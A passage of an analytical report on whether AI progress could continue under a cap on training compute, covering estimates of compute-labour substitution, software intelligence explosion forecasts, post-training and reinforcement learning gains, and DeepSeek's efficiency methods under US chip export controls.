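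Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from company data. They compiled wages, staff numbers, compute and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They measured how much the companies' mix of compute and labour changed as compute became much cheaper relative to labour. Their estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which suggests that labour can easily replace compute.

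A second estimate replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a laboratory can run near the size of its largest training run. This may be the more relevant input because, as frontier models grow, a laboratory may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. With this change, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without more large experiments.

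If σ is above 1, AI researchers on fixed hardware could set off explosive growth in efficiency, provided λ is greater than β. If σ is below 1, they could do so only if ideas became easier to find as the field advanced, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The data are insufficient to determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu could not observe research compute, so they assumed that every company spent one-third as much on it as on training each year. As they acknowledge, this assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, which accounts for much of the close fit (an R² of 0.98). The first estimate is also uncertain. It fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1, when they calculated the price of compute differently, although they describe the results of all their checks as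 qualitatively similar.

A cap on individual runs would make the pessimistic version less pessimistic, because a laboratory could run more near-frontier experiments as it acquired more chips.

### The case for acceleration from software alone

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that AI systems able to do all AI research could speed up progress without any new hardware. They accept that ideas get harder to find. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson gave the example of one AI researcher that takes three months to write three papers, which together double how efficiently it runs. The same chips can then run two copies. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies finish in two months and progress accelerates, but if it takes eight, they need four months and progress slows down.

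Progress therefore accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice the effort of the one before. When labour is the only input to the production function, this condition is λ > β. Davidson cited evidence from image recognition that each doubling takes only slightly less than twice the effort of the one before, but stressed that the data were noisy.

His example needs no experiments, and he called the cost of experiments the strongest objection to a rapid acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) answers that objection at length. Sceptics at Epoch AI had pointed to an estimate that σ, the elasticity of substitution, is about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. With that value and equal weights on the two inputs, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make software progress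 only about six times as fast.

Forethought thinks this figure tells us little about AI research. Such estimates usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, but automation could change it by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter ones. The median guess of eight surveyed AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if all of a laboratory's researchers were as good as its best one. Automated researchers might also waste less compute, for example by catching bugs before an experiment starts. These are reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research than in a factory, but they don't give a value for it.

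A more fundamental argument is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on a fixed supply of chips. If efficiency doubles, they can run twice as many on models of a given capability. A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the frontier matter, and that these still need as much compute as before. Forethought responds that training runs grew faster than the supply of chips over the previous decade, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. But if many innovations save more compute in larger runs, the growth of training runs may have kept measured progress steady. A cap would stop that growth, so the past decade is weaker evidence than Forethought suggests that progress would continue under a cap.

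Forethought concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, and that a compute bottleneck in this range would make little difference until labour had grown by many orders of magnitude. In the table, however, the bottleneck already makes a difference at 1,000 times the labour, where research effort rises 32-fold if σ is 1 but only 10-fold if it is 0.83.

The ceiling also depends on the starting weights. A reader of the Alignment Forum version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* objected that such calculations rest on an unstated assumption about how scarce compute or labour already is at laboratories. If compute has one-third of the weight instead of half, as in Whitfill and colleagues' version with researchers, the ceiling at a σ of 0.71 rises from about 6 to 16.

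The resulting forecasts are little more than informed guesses. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, software alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold in under a year, an increase that would take more than ten years at a rate of threefold a year. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give about a 60% chance that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Tadepalli's model doesn't show how a compute bottleneck would affect these numbers, because he deliberately left such bottlenecks out. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, think the data behind the whole debate are less reliable than most people realise. Cunningham and colleagues describe a useful experiment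 that would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress, but it would be expensive.

### The feedback from current AI systems

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know σ by asking how much AI already adds to research. In their model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help to find better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself, with compute and human labour held constant, if

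return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Both grew about threefold a year, so the ratio is 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the common benchmark scale of Ho and colleagues, and estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To keep up the pace after efficiency doubles, research effort must also double. It would do so if each of the 4.5 points raised research effort by about 15%.

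The best available evidence suggests that the real figure is lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear benefit for engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, but even if it is accurate, productivity rose by only 9% per point. A doubling of efficiency would then raise research effort about 1.5-fold, but the next doubling needs twice the effort.

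Feedback this weak cannot sustain an acceleration, but it could still matter a great deal under a cap. In the frozen-compute example with β equal to 1, it would offset a little over half of the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which is equivalent to lowering β to about 0.44. The four-year gain would rise from 5.4-fold to about 12-fold. If the true productivity gain was twofold, the top of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey, the four-year gain would be about sevenfold. These figures assume that total research effort rises by the same proportion as engineers' productivity. The benefit would be smaller if experiments are the bottleneck.

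The 15% threshold is also sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold a year, an estimate for pretraining up to 2023, but their survey of the evidence also includes Epoch AI's estimate of tenfold a year for all training. At the tenfold rate, with the same growth in research effort, the return to research roughly doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the 9% estimate would be above it. If research effort has been growing faster than threefold a year, the threshold rises again. Their finding that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining is therefore less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests.

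Most signs from the laboratories suggest the feedback is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In April 2026, Anthropic compared the research decisions of its Mythos Preview model with those of human researchers and found the model's were better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. These figures all come from companies describing their own products. Lines of code are a poor measure of discovery, and the 100-fold increase may have started from a very small share.

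Gains from AI help with one part of the work can also run out quickly. Suppose two steps of training each use half the compute, and AI researchers find a way to do one of them with almost no compute. Overall efficiency roughly doubles, but further work on that step adds almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect such short bursts of progress, especially in work where AI systems can check their results with few resources.

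Their appendix gives a stronger reason for progress to stall at fixed compute. In an extreme version of scale dependence, capability equals C multiplied by the smaller of A and C. Better algorithms raise capability until A equals C, then do nothing until C grows. A training cap would then stop progress completely, however many AI researchers were at work. But researchers may have found so many methods that favour large runs because they expected runs to keep growing, and a permanent limit would change what they look for.

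### Automated researchers under a training cap

A cap on training compute restricts the making of new models, but not the use of existing ones as automated researchers. When a laboratory uses a model to write code or analyse results, it is running the model rather than training it, so the compute does not count towards the cap. Chips that the cap leaves idle could run more copies of the model.

Ten thousand H100s perform about 10^19 FLOP per second at full speed. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP to produce one, so in theory the cluster could generate 50 million tokens per second. A similar calculation in Davidson's talk gave 40 million. At a tenth of full speed, the cluster could still run 100,000 copies of the model at once, each producing 50 tokens per second.

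How much those copies could achieve depends on the type of cap. Under a per-run limit, they could test their ideas in any number of smaller runs, so labour and experiments could grow together. If a cap on total training compute included experiments, they could test few of their ideas, and the benefit of their extra labour would depend on σ. Even then, they could work on reducing the compute needed to run a model, which requires little or no training. Each saving would let the same hardware run more automated researchers. To restrict this work, a government would also have to limit the use of AI in research, as Larsen and Dean's 15% share does.

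Current systems might waste much of this capacity. METR had AI agents try to speed up training in the NanoGPT contest and measured how their results improved with spending. The agents found the first improvements for little money, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than the returns to human labour did. Running 100,000 copies of such an agent would mostly produce the same easy improvements. More capable agents might not have this problem, but under a training cap developers would have to create them through better methods alone.

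## Gains made after pretraining

After pretraining a model, developers do much more work to make it useful, and some of this work takes very little compute. A developer that had reached a cap on pretraining could therefore keep improving its existing models, though how far would depend partly on which calculations count toward the cap.

### Which methods a cap would count

| Method | What it involves | Where the compute goes | Would a cap on training compute count it? |
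|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Training the model further on a small set of chosen examples | A short extra training run | Yes, but it usually adds little |
| Reinforcement learning | Having the model attempt tasks and strengthening whatever led to success | Generating the attempts and updating the model | Yes, if the rules include the attempts |
| Longer reasoning | Letting the model write out more working before it answers | Every answer | No |
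| Tools and agents | Connecting the model to a search engine or calculator, or running copies that divide up a task | Every use, sometimes after brief fine-tuning | Only the fine-tuning |
| Distillation | Training a model on a stronger model's outputs | Generating the outputs and training on them | The new model's training, but perhaps not the stronger model's work |

Training and use are hard to separate in reinforcement learning. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), some chips generated a model's attempts at mathematics problems while others updated its parameters. Generating those attempts takes the same kind of calculation as answering customers' questions, so a rule that counted only the updates would miss the computation used to generate them.

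Distillation raises a similar problem. Training compute is hard to measure if a larger model may have generated some of the training data, as Epoch AI notes in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. A hardware cap avoids these questions of definition because all five methods need chips.

### From tools to reasoning models

Davidson and colleagues' 2023 review, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated what such methods were worth before reasoning models existed. Most gave the same improvement on a benchmark as at least five times the training compute, and some gave more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, but the cost of using the model varied enormously:

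| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | Over 20× on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting a model to think step by step | Over 9× on many benchmarks | None | 10× |
| Generating 100 solutions and having a second model choose one | Over 26× on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200× |
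| Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10× on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Training a model on human examples and preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900× at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | 0.31% | Unchanged |

The InstructGPT result shows why multiplying these gains together is a mistake. A pretrained model tends to continue an instruction instead of carrying it out, so extra pretraining is a very inefficient way to teach it to follow instructions. The 3,900-fold gain measures that inefficiency on one kind of task. Davidson and colleagues also found that many methods worked only in large enough models, and they did not know how the gains would change with further scale.

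The move to reasoning models brought a broader improvement. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024 after training it with reinforcement learning. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Berg fitted a curve relating training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's earlier models, then used it to estimate how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On a set of difficult science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, their central estimate was ten times, with a range from 1 to 100. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute.

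Reasoning models took much more compute to run. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as much text with extended thinking switched on. Ho and Berg found that the extra training and the longer thinking contributed about equally to the gains, so in a tenfold gain each would account for a roughly threefold improvement. A training cap would count only the compute used for the extra training.

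Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, used the same data and attributed most of the gains to longer thinking. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he compared the models at equal answer lengths. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as much as its predecessor even without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg's method counts some of the benefit of longer answers as a gain from training.

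The tenfold figure is rough because it depends on a few pairs of models and on guesses about which base model each reasoning model came from. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and the gains were largest in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. Still, a developer forbidden to pretrain anything larger than GPT-4o could have achieved almost all of this improvement.

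### Capability and pretraining loss

The loss figures Jakub Pachocki published in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* offer another way to separate pretraining from what follows it. They measure how well OpenAI's models predict code from the company's codebase, before any reasoning. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8, with a loss of 0.76 for the model that solved open mathematics problems. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next token was about 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model that solved the mathematics problems.

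The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. This reading depends on the graph because Pachocki's text gives no loss for GPT-5.2, but other parts of the text are consistent with it. Pachocki writes that step-by-step reasoning greatly raises capability without lowering the loss, and a footnote describes a steep acceleration in 2026, after GPT-5.2.

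Capability rose a great deal while the loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI found dramatic benchmark gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, OpenAI's best score rose from 147 for o3 in April 2025 to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro that December. At the 4.5 points per doubling that Cunningham and colleagues estimated, this is equivalent to about a 3.4-fold increase in effective compute in eight months. Some gains came far too quickly for a new round of pretraining to be the likely cause. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, up from 17.6% for GPT-5.1 four weeks earlier, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*.

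The flat stretch may partly reflect how OpenAI measured the loss. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the procedure that splits text into tokens, when it introduced GPT-4o. As Taylor and McCoy explain in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, differences between tokenizers distort comparisons of loss. Suppose the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens. Each token then carries more information, and a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. If OpenAI did not correct for the change, the graph hides some progress in pretraining.

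Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI had little held-out data to test on. Testing on code adds uncertainty too, since a model could improve at predicting other text without improving much on OpenAI's codebase. Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, so a small fall in loss could be a larger advance than it seems.

Even if the flat stretch is real, it does not show that capability rose without more compute, because reinforcement learning was using a growing amount. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes how OpenAI then built GPT-5 by scaling up post-training on a smaller model. GPT-5 used less total training compute than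 GPT-4.5, so a cap on individual runs at GPT-4.5's level would not have prevented it.

Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) claims that the newest methods, applied to GPT-4's training compute, would have produced a system not much worse than o3. It puts overall algorithmic progress at about 4.5-fold a year, compared with the threefold usually quoted for pretraining loss, because reinforcement learning and better data can improve performance without reducing the loss. The 4.5-fold figure is one researcher's best guess, and he says he is sympathetic to much higher ones.

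Pretraining began to improve again in 2026. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data, using the same tokenizer, and reported a loss of 0.819, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's. Pachocki attributes the recent fall in OpenAI's loss mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. Post-training alone therefore can't account for the later gains in capability.

### The rising cost of reinforcement learning

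Reinforcement learning took little compute at first because developers did little of it. R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from DeepSeek, used 100,000 chip-hours for reinforcement learning, 3.75% of the amount used for its pretraining. By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

For most other models, outsiders have to guess how much chip time reinforcement learning took. Redwood Research guesses that for o3 it took about as much as GPT-4's pretraining. Ord reports that it is widely believed to have taken much less than the pretraining of o3's own base model, and uses a tenth as an example.

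The starting share matters because it determines what the next tenfold increase costs:

| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pretraining | Total training compute, relative to pretraining | Increase in the total if reinforcement learning grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.09× |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.8× |
| 100% | 2 | 5.5× |
| 1,000% | 11 | 9.2× |

Ord argues that the returns on reinforcement learning are poor once developers have to pay full price for it. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 33% to 66%. Using 100 times as much compute to answer the questions raised it from about 20% to 80%. The slope for reinforcement learning is half as steep, so matching the second improvement would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. This fits a later chart covering o1 and o3, in which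 a 10,000-fold increase raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

As a rule of thumb, ten times as much reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as letting it reason three times as long. Ord combines this with older estimates of the tradeoff between training and inference to make what he calls an educated guess that an advance like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning.

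Suppose a cap allows 10^26 FLOP for all of a model's training, and the developer uses 1% of that for reinforcement learning. Splitting the compute evenly between pretraining and reinforcement learning would raise reinforcement learning 50-fold and roughly halve pretraining. By Ord's rule, the extra reinforcement learning would improve the model about as much as letting it reason seven times as long. The developer can make this transfer only once, and Ord thought in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably already close to an even split.

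Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that Ord had little data, and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. Reinforcement learning also makes some tasks possible that the earlier model could not do with any amount of extra thinking, and a rule for exchanging training compute for inference compute does not account for this. A developer under a cap would keep benefiting from both better methods and new abilities.

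### Where the returns level off

Khatri and colleagues studied how much the method matters in experiments that took more than 400,000 chip-hours. They found that the success rate R follows an S-curve as compute C increases:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, ten times C_mid gives 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times gives 99%, so the second tenfold increase adds little.

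Many common adjustments changed only how quickly a model approached its performance ceiling, but some raised the ceiling. Doing the model's final calculation at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. If the fitted curves are right, no amount of compute would have taken the version without this change to 0.61, so the compute-equivalent gain at that level is unlimited. Such an improvement could matter a great deal to a developer who can't buy more compute.

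The results also suggest that researchers could find such improvements without enormous runs. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of one run and accurately predicted the next 50,000. Most of their comparisons used 16,000 chip-hours or fewer. Some methods that led in short runs fell behind in longer ones, but researchers could often see this early from the fitted curves.

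Their main experiments used one model with 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems, and prediction seems harder elsewhere. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that forecasts were highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning. Most runs with limited compute also stop long before the curve flattens, so they provide little evidence of where the ceiling is.

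The ceiling also depends on the pretrained model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that in Khatri and colleagues' work, a larger model matched and then passed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured this dependence in chess, where it was practical to vary both stages. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. Models with a lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and those pretrained on more games also improved faster. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics.

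For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning instead of pretraining rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. When compute was limited, the model gained more from further pretraining than from reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning made the chess models much more likely to solve a puzzle on the first try. In the larger models, however, it hardly changed the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 tries. More pretraining often raised that chance more. Much of the gain therefore came from more reliably solving puzzles the models could already sometimes solve. On some hard puzzles, however, reinforcement learning led the model to choose correct moves it had almost never chosen before. If large language models behave similarly, a developer whose pretraining is frozen could make its models considerably more reliable but would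 find it harder to extend the range of problems they can solve.

Developers also need suitable tasks with answers they can check. In May 2025, Redwood Research thought that a shortage of these tasks limited reinforcement learning more than compute did, and that companies had enough chips for about 30 times the reinforcement learning compute used for o3. Under a cap, developers could still pay people to write tasks or have existing models generate them, and neither would necessarily count as training.

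## China's laboratories under chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers have therefore worked for four years with fewer and slower chips than their American competitors, which makes them the closest real-world example of AI research under a hardware limit. Many people believe the shortage made them more inventive. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because engineers there were finding ways to use limited compute more efficiently.

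If export controls led Chinese developers to invent more efficient methods than they would have with free access to chips, a training-compute cap could also speed up the algorithmic progress that undermines it. Efficient Chinese models are not enough to show that the controls had this effect, because American developers also improve their methods every year.

### The controls since 2022

| Date | Change in US policy | Nvidia AI chips that Chinese companies could still buy |
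|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First limits on chips above set performance levels | H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits, which covered the H800 | H20, which is less efficient for training |
| December 2024 | Further limits, mainly on chipmaking equipment | H20 |
| 2025 | Restrictions on the H20, then approval of some sales from August | H20, with US permission |
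| December 2025 | Approval of the more powerful H200 for selected customers, with a 25% charge | H200, in small numbers from February 2026 |
| November 2026 | Licences for large amounts of computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad | No change |

Amodei points out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the H100 was never legal to sell in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the 2023 and 2024 changes to the export controls as attempts to close loopholes. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule for chip sales worldwide that exempted certain allies and small orders, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The government never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

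After the US decided to allow limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, authorised sales there brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026, according to Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that US officials hoped limited sales would slow China's development of its own chips, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation stayed off limits. Beijing considered limiting purchases to protect Chinese chipmakers.

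### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company financed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, became the main example of Chinese efficiency after it released V3 in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 a month later. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the company's engineers, explains that their network design could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but DeepSeek installed just over two thousand because of "policy and regulatory constraints". This is direct evidence that the controls limited the size of its cluster.

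V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP at six operations per active parameter per token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), that training and the later stages took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

Outsiders cannot check how many tokens DeepSeek used, but the figures are consistent with one another. Standard formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) give 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours for a model like V3. The paper concludes that DeepSeek's architecture still follows earlier scaling laws.

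The $5.6 million covers only V3's official training, though newspapers and investors compared it with the billions that American companies spend. DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and tests of architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the price of buying the cluster. According to unconfirmed reports, DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. Amodei puts their cost at about $1 billion, or 180 times the figure for V3. If the reports are right, V3's training used about 4% of the company's chips for two months.

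### How V3 saves resources

Like multi-query attention, DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention shrinks the data a model stores about earlier tokens, which can fill a chip's memory when texts are long. It compresses the data for all attention heads into one short vector per token, then reconstructs each head's data from that vector. V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1-405B. On a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, a 100,000-token document would therefore take up 7 gigabytes instead of 52. The method mainly makes models cheaper to run, including when they generate attempts for reinforcement learning.

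Mixture of experts saves training compute by using only part of the model for each token. Each of DeepSeek-V3's expert layers contains 256 specialised experts and a shared one, and a router sends each token to the shared expert and eight of the others. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, roughly a tenth of what Llama 3.1-405B needs. However, a router may send too many tokens to a few experts and leave the chips that hold the others idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek mostly replaced the penalty with a small adjustment that lowers an expert's chance of selection when it receives too many tokens and raises it when it receives too few.

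DeepSeek also did most of V3's matrix multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the more common 16-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed. Eight bits cover a narrow range of values, so a single very large number can make all the numbers that share its scale less accurate. DeepSeek reduced this error by giving small groups of numbers their own scales. The H800 also loses precision when it adds up 8-bit products, with errors of almost 2% in one test, so DeepSeek regularly moved partial sums to a more precise part of the chip.

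DeepSeek, though known for its thrift, ran large experiments before relying on 8-bit training. It trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each, and the loss stayed within 0.25% of the result with 16 bits. The larger test model was similar to DeepSeek-V2, which uses 21 billion parameters per token, so that test took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. This is more than ten times the level at which the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require approval.

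DeepSeek's communication methods are its most direct response to the controls. Chips in the same server exchange data over links called NVLink, and Nvidia cut the H800's NVLink speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to comply with US rules. Developers often split each layer of a large model among several chips, which must then exchange results constantly. DeepSeek avoided this in training because the slower links made it inefficient. It instead put different layers and experts on different chips, but sending tokens between servers then took about as long as the calculations. Its DualPipe schedule avoids much of that delay by having the chips process one batch of data while they send another. DeepSeek also limited each token's eight experts to at most four servers, when they could otherwise have been spread across eight servers.

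| Method | Main saving | Does it answer a specific limit of the H800? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention compression | Memory when the model runs | No |
| Mixture of experts | Training compute | No, but it helps anyone short of compute |
| 8-bit training | Training time and memory | No, other Hopper chips have the same precision problem |
| Not splitting layers among chips, and DualPipe | Time lost to communication | Yes, the slower NVLink |
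| At most four servers per token | Traffic between servers | Partly, because an H100 cluster also has slow links between servers |

The methods prompted most directly by the controls therefore work around a handicap that American developers did not have. Under a cap on FLOP, they would save time but would not reduce the number of operations. The two methods that most reduce the compute or memory a model needs, mixture of experts and attention compression, would appeal to any developer, whatever chips it used.

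### The case that scarcity helped

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described the chip shortage as a reason for the company's research. In July 2024 he told a Chinese interviewer that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to the translation in *Deepseek*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk. He also said that while most Chinese companies copied the architecture of Meta's Llama, DeepSeek looked for new designs that would give stronger models with limited resources.

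Liang apparently made the point more bluntly to investors in 2026. In a transcript that The Low Down published but Liang has not confirmed, he says Chinese companies may have a structural cost advantage over American ones: "because they don't have to do it, they don't develop the capability".

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that developers short of compute may be more willing to risk unusual designs that could save a lot of it. A company with much larger training runs loses more if an untested design fails, so it may stay with methods it knows.

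*Whack-a-Chip* (2024) describes how Chinese companies other than DeepSeek, including Tencent, also got more out of chips that the controls still allowed. But it also finds that major Chinese companies were still obtaining restricted chips, so the efficiency gains did not come from companies that relied only on permitted hardware.

Liang's interview also contains evidence against a strong version of the claim. He estimated that after almost two years of controls, the best Chinese developers still needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed one doubling to weaker model designs and training methods, and another to less efficient use of data.

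Most of those developers faced the same controls as DeepSeek but copied Llama, so scarcity alone cannot explain why DeepSeek did something different. DeepSeek had advantages that did not depend on a shortage of chips. A later discussion in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* points to the company's freedom from pressure to earn revenue and its experience running its own data centre, probably since 2019. Liang said attention compression began with a young researcher's personal interest, and a team then spent months making it work.

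### Was V3 unusually efficient?

Amodei argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's V3 was roughly what one should have expected even without chip scarcity. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier. He estimated that the cost of training an equally good model fell fourfold each year, so matching Sonnet should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. He considered V3 weaker than Sonnet by the equivalent of about a factor of two in compute, so it would be normal for V3 to cost an eighth as much as Sonnet.

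If Sonnet cost $30 million, for example, this trend would predict about $3.8 million for V3, less than the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported. Anthropic has not published Sonnet's exact cost, so outsiders cannot check the comparison. Amodei also runs a competitor and was arguing for stricter controls. Still, Sonnet's training cost is a more suitable comparison than the company-wide budgets that made V3's cost look extraordinarily low.

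Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion from public models. V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1-405B with about a tenth of the compute, which Epoch AI called impressive but not highly unusual when efficiency improves about threefold a year. But Llama came out only five months before V3, and at that rate five months would reduce the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.6. A better explanation for most of the difference is that Llama was a poor benchmark for efficiency. It used all its parameters for every token, even though mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of them, had existed for years.

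Companies with plenty of chips have also produced many of the most important efficiency gains. Google researchers invented the Transformer and multi-query attention, and did much of the early work on mixture of experts. OpenAI developed scaling laws and the first reasoning models. Amodei adds that every frontier company regularly finds efficiency improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and occasionally 10-fold. American laboratories keep many of these secret, whereas DeepSeek publishes its methods, so outsiders can easily overestimate China's share of the world's efficiency research.

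Nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have done with unlimited H100s, the comparison that would settle how export controls affected its algorithmic progress. It might have worked less on communication between chips. It could also have run more experiments and found other improvements sooner, though Barnett thinks export controls do little to slow algorithmic research.

### An attempt to measure the effect

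*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) looks for changes in the behavior of Chinese developers and researchers around the time of the controls. It examines how often people copied code repositories on GitHub, a software-sharing site, in the weeks around four US policy announcements between 2022 and 2024. Copying of language-model repositories rose by 0.143 copies per repository per week in the group the paper associates with China, compared with 0.012 in the American group.

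The same study also found that after the third quarter of 2022, China published more papers relative to the United States on subjects such as compressing models, fine-tuning them efficiently and running them on small devices.

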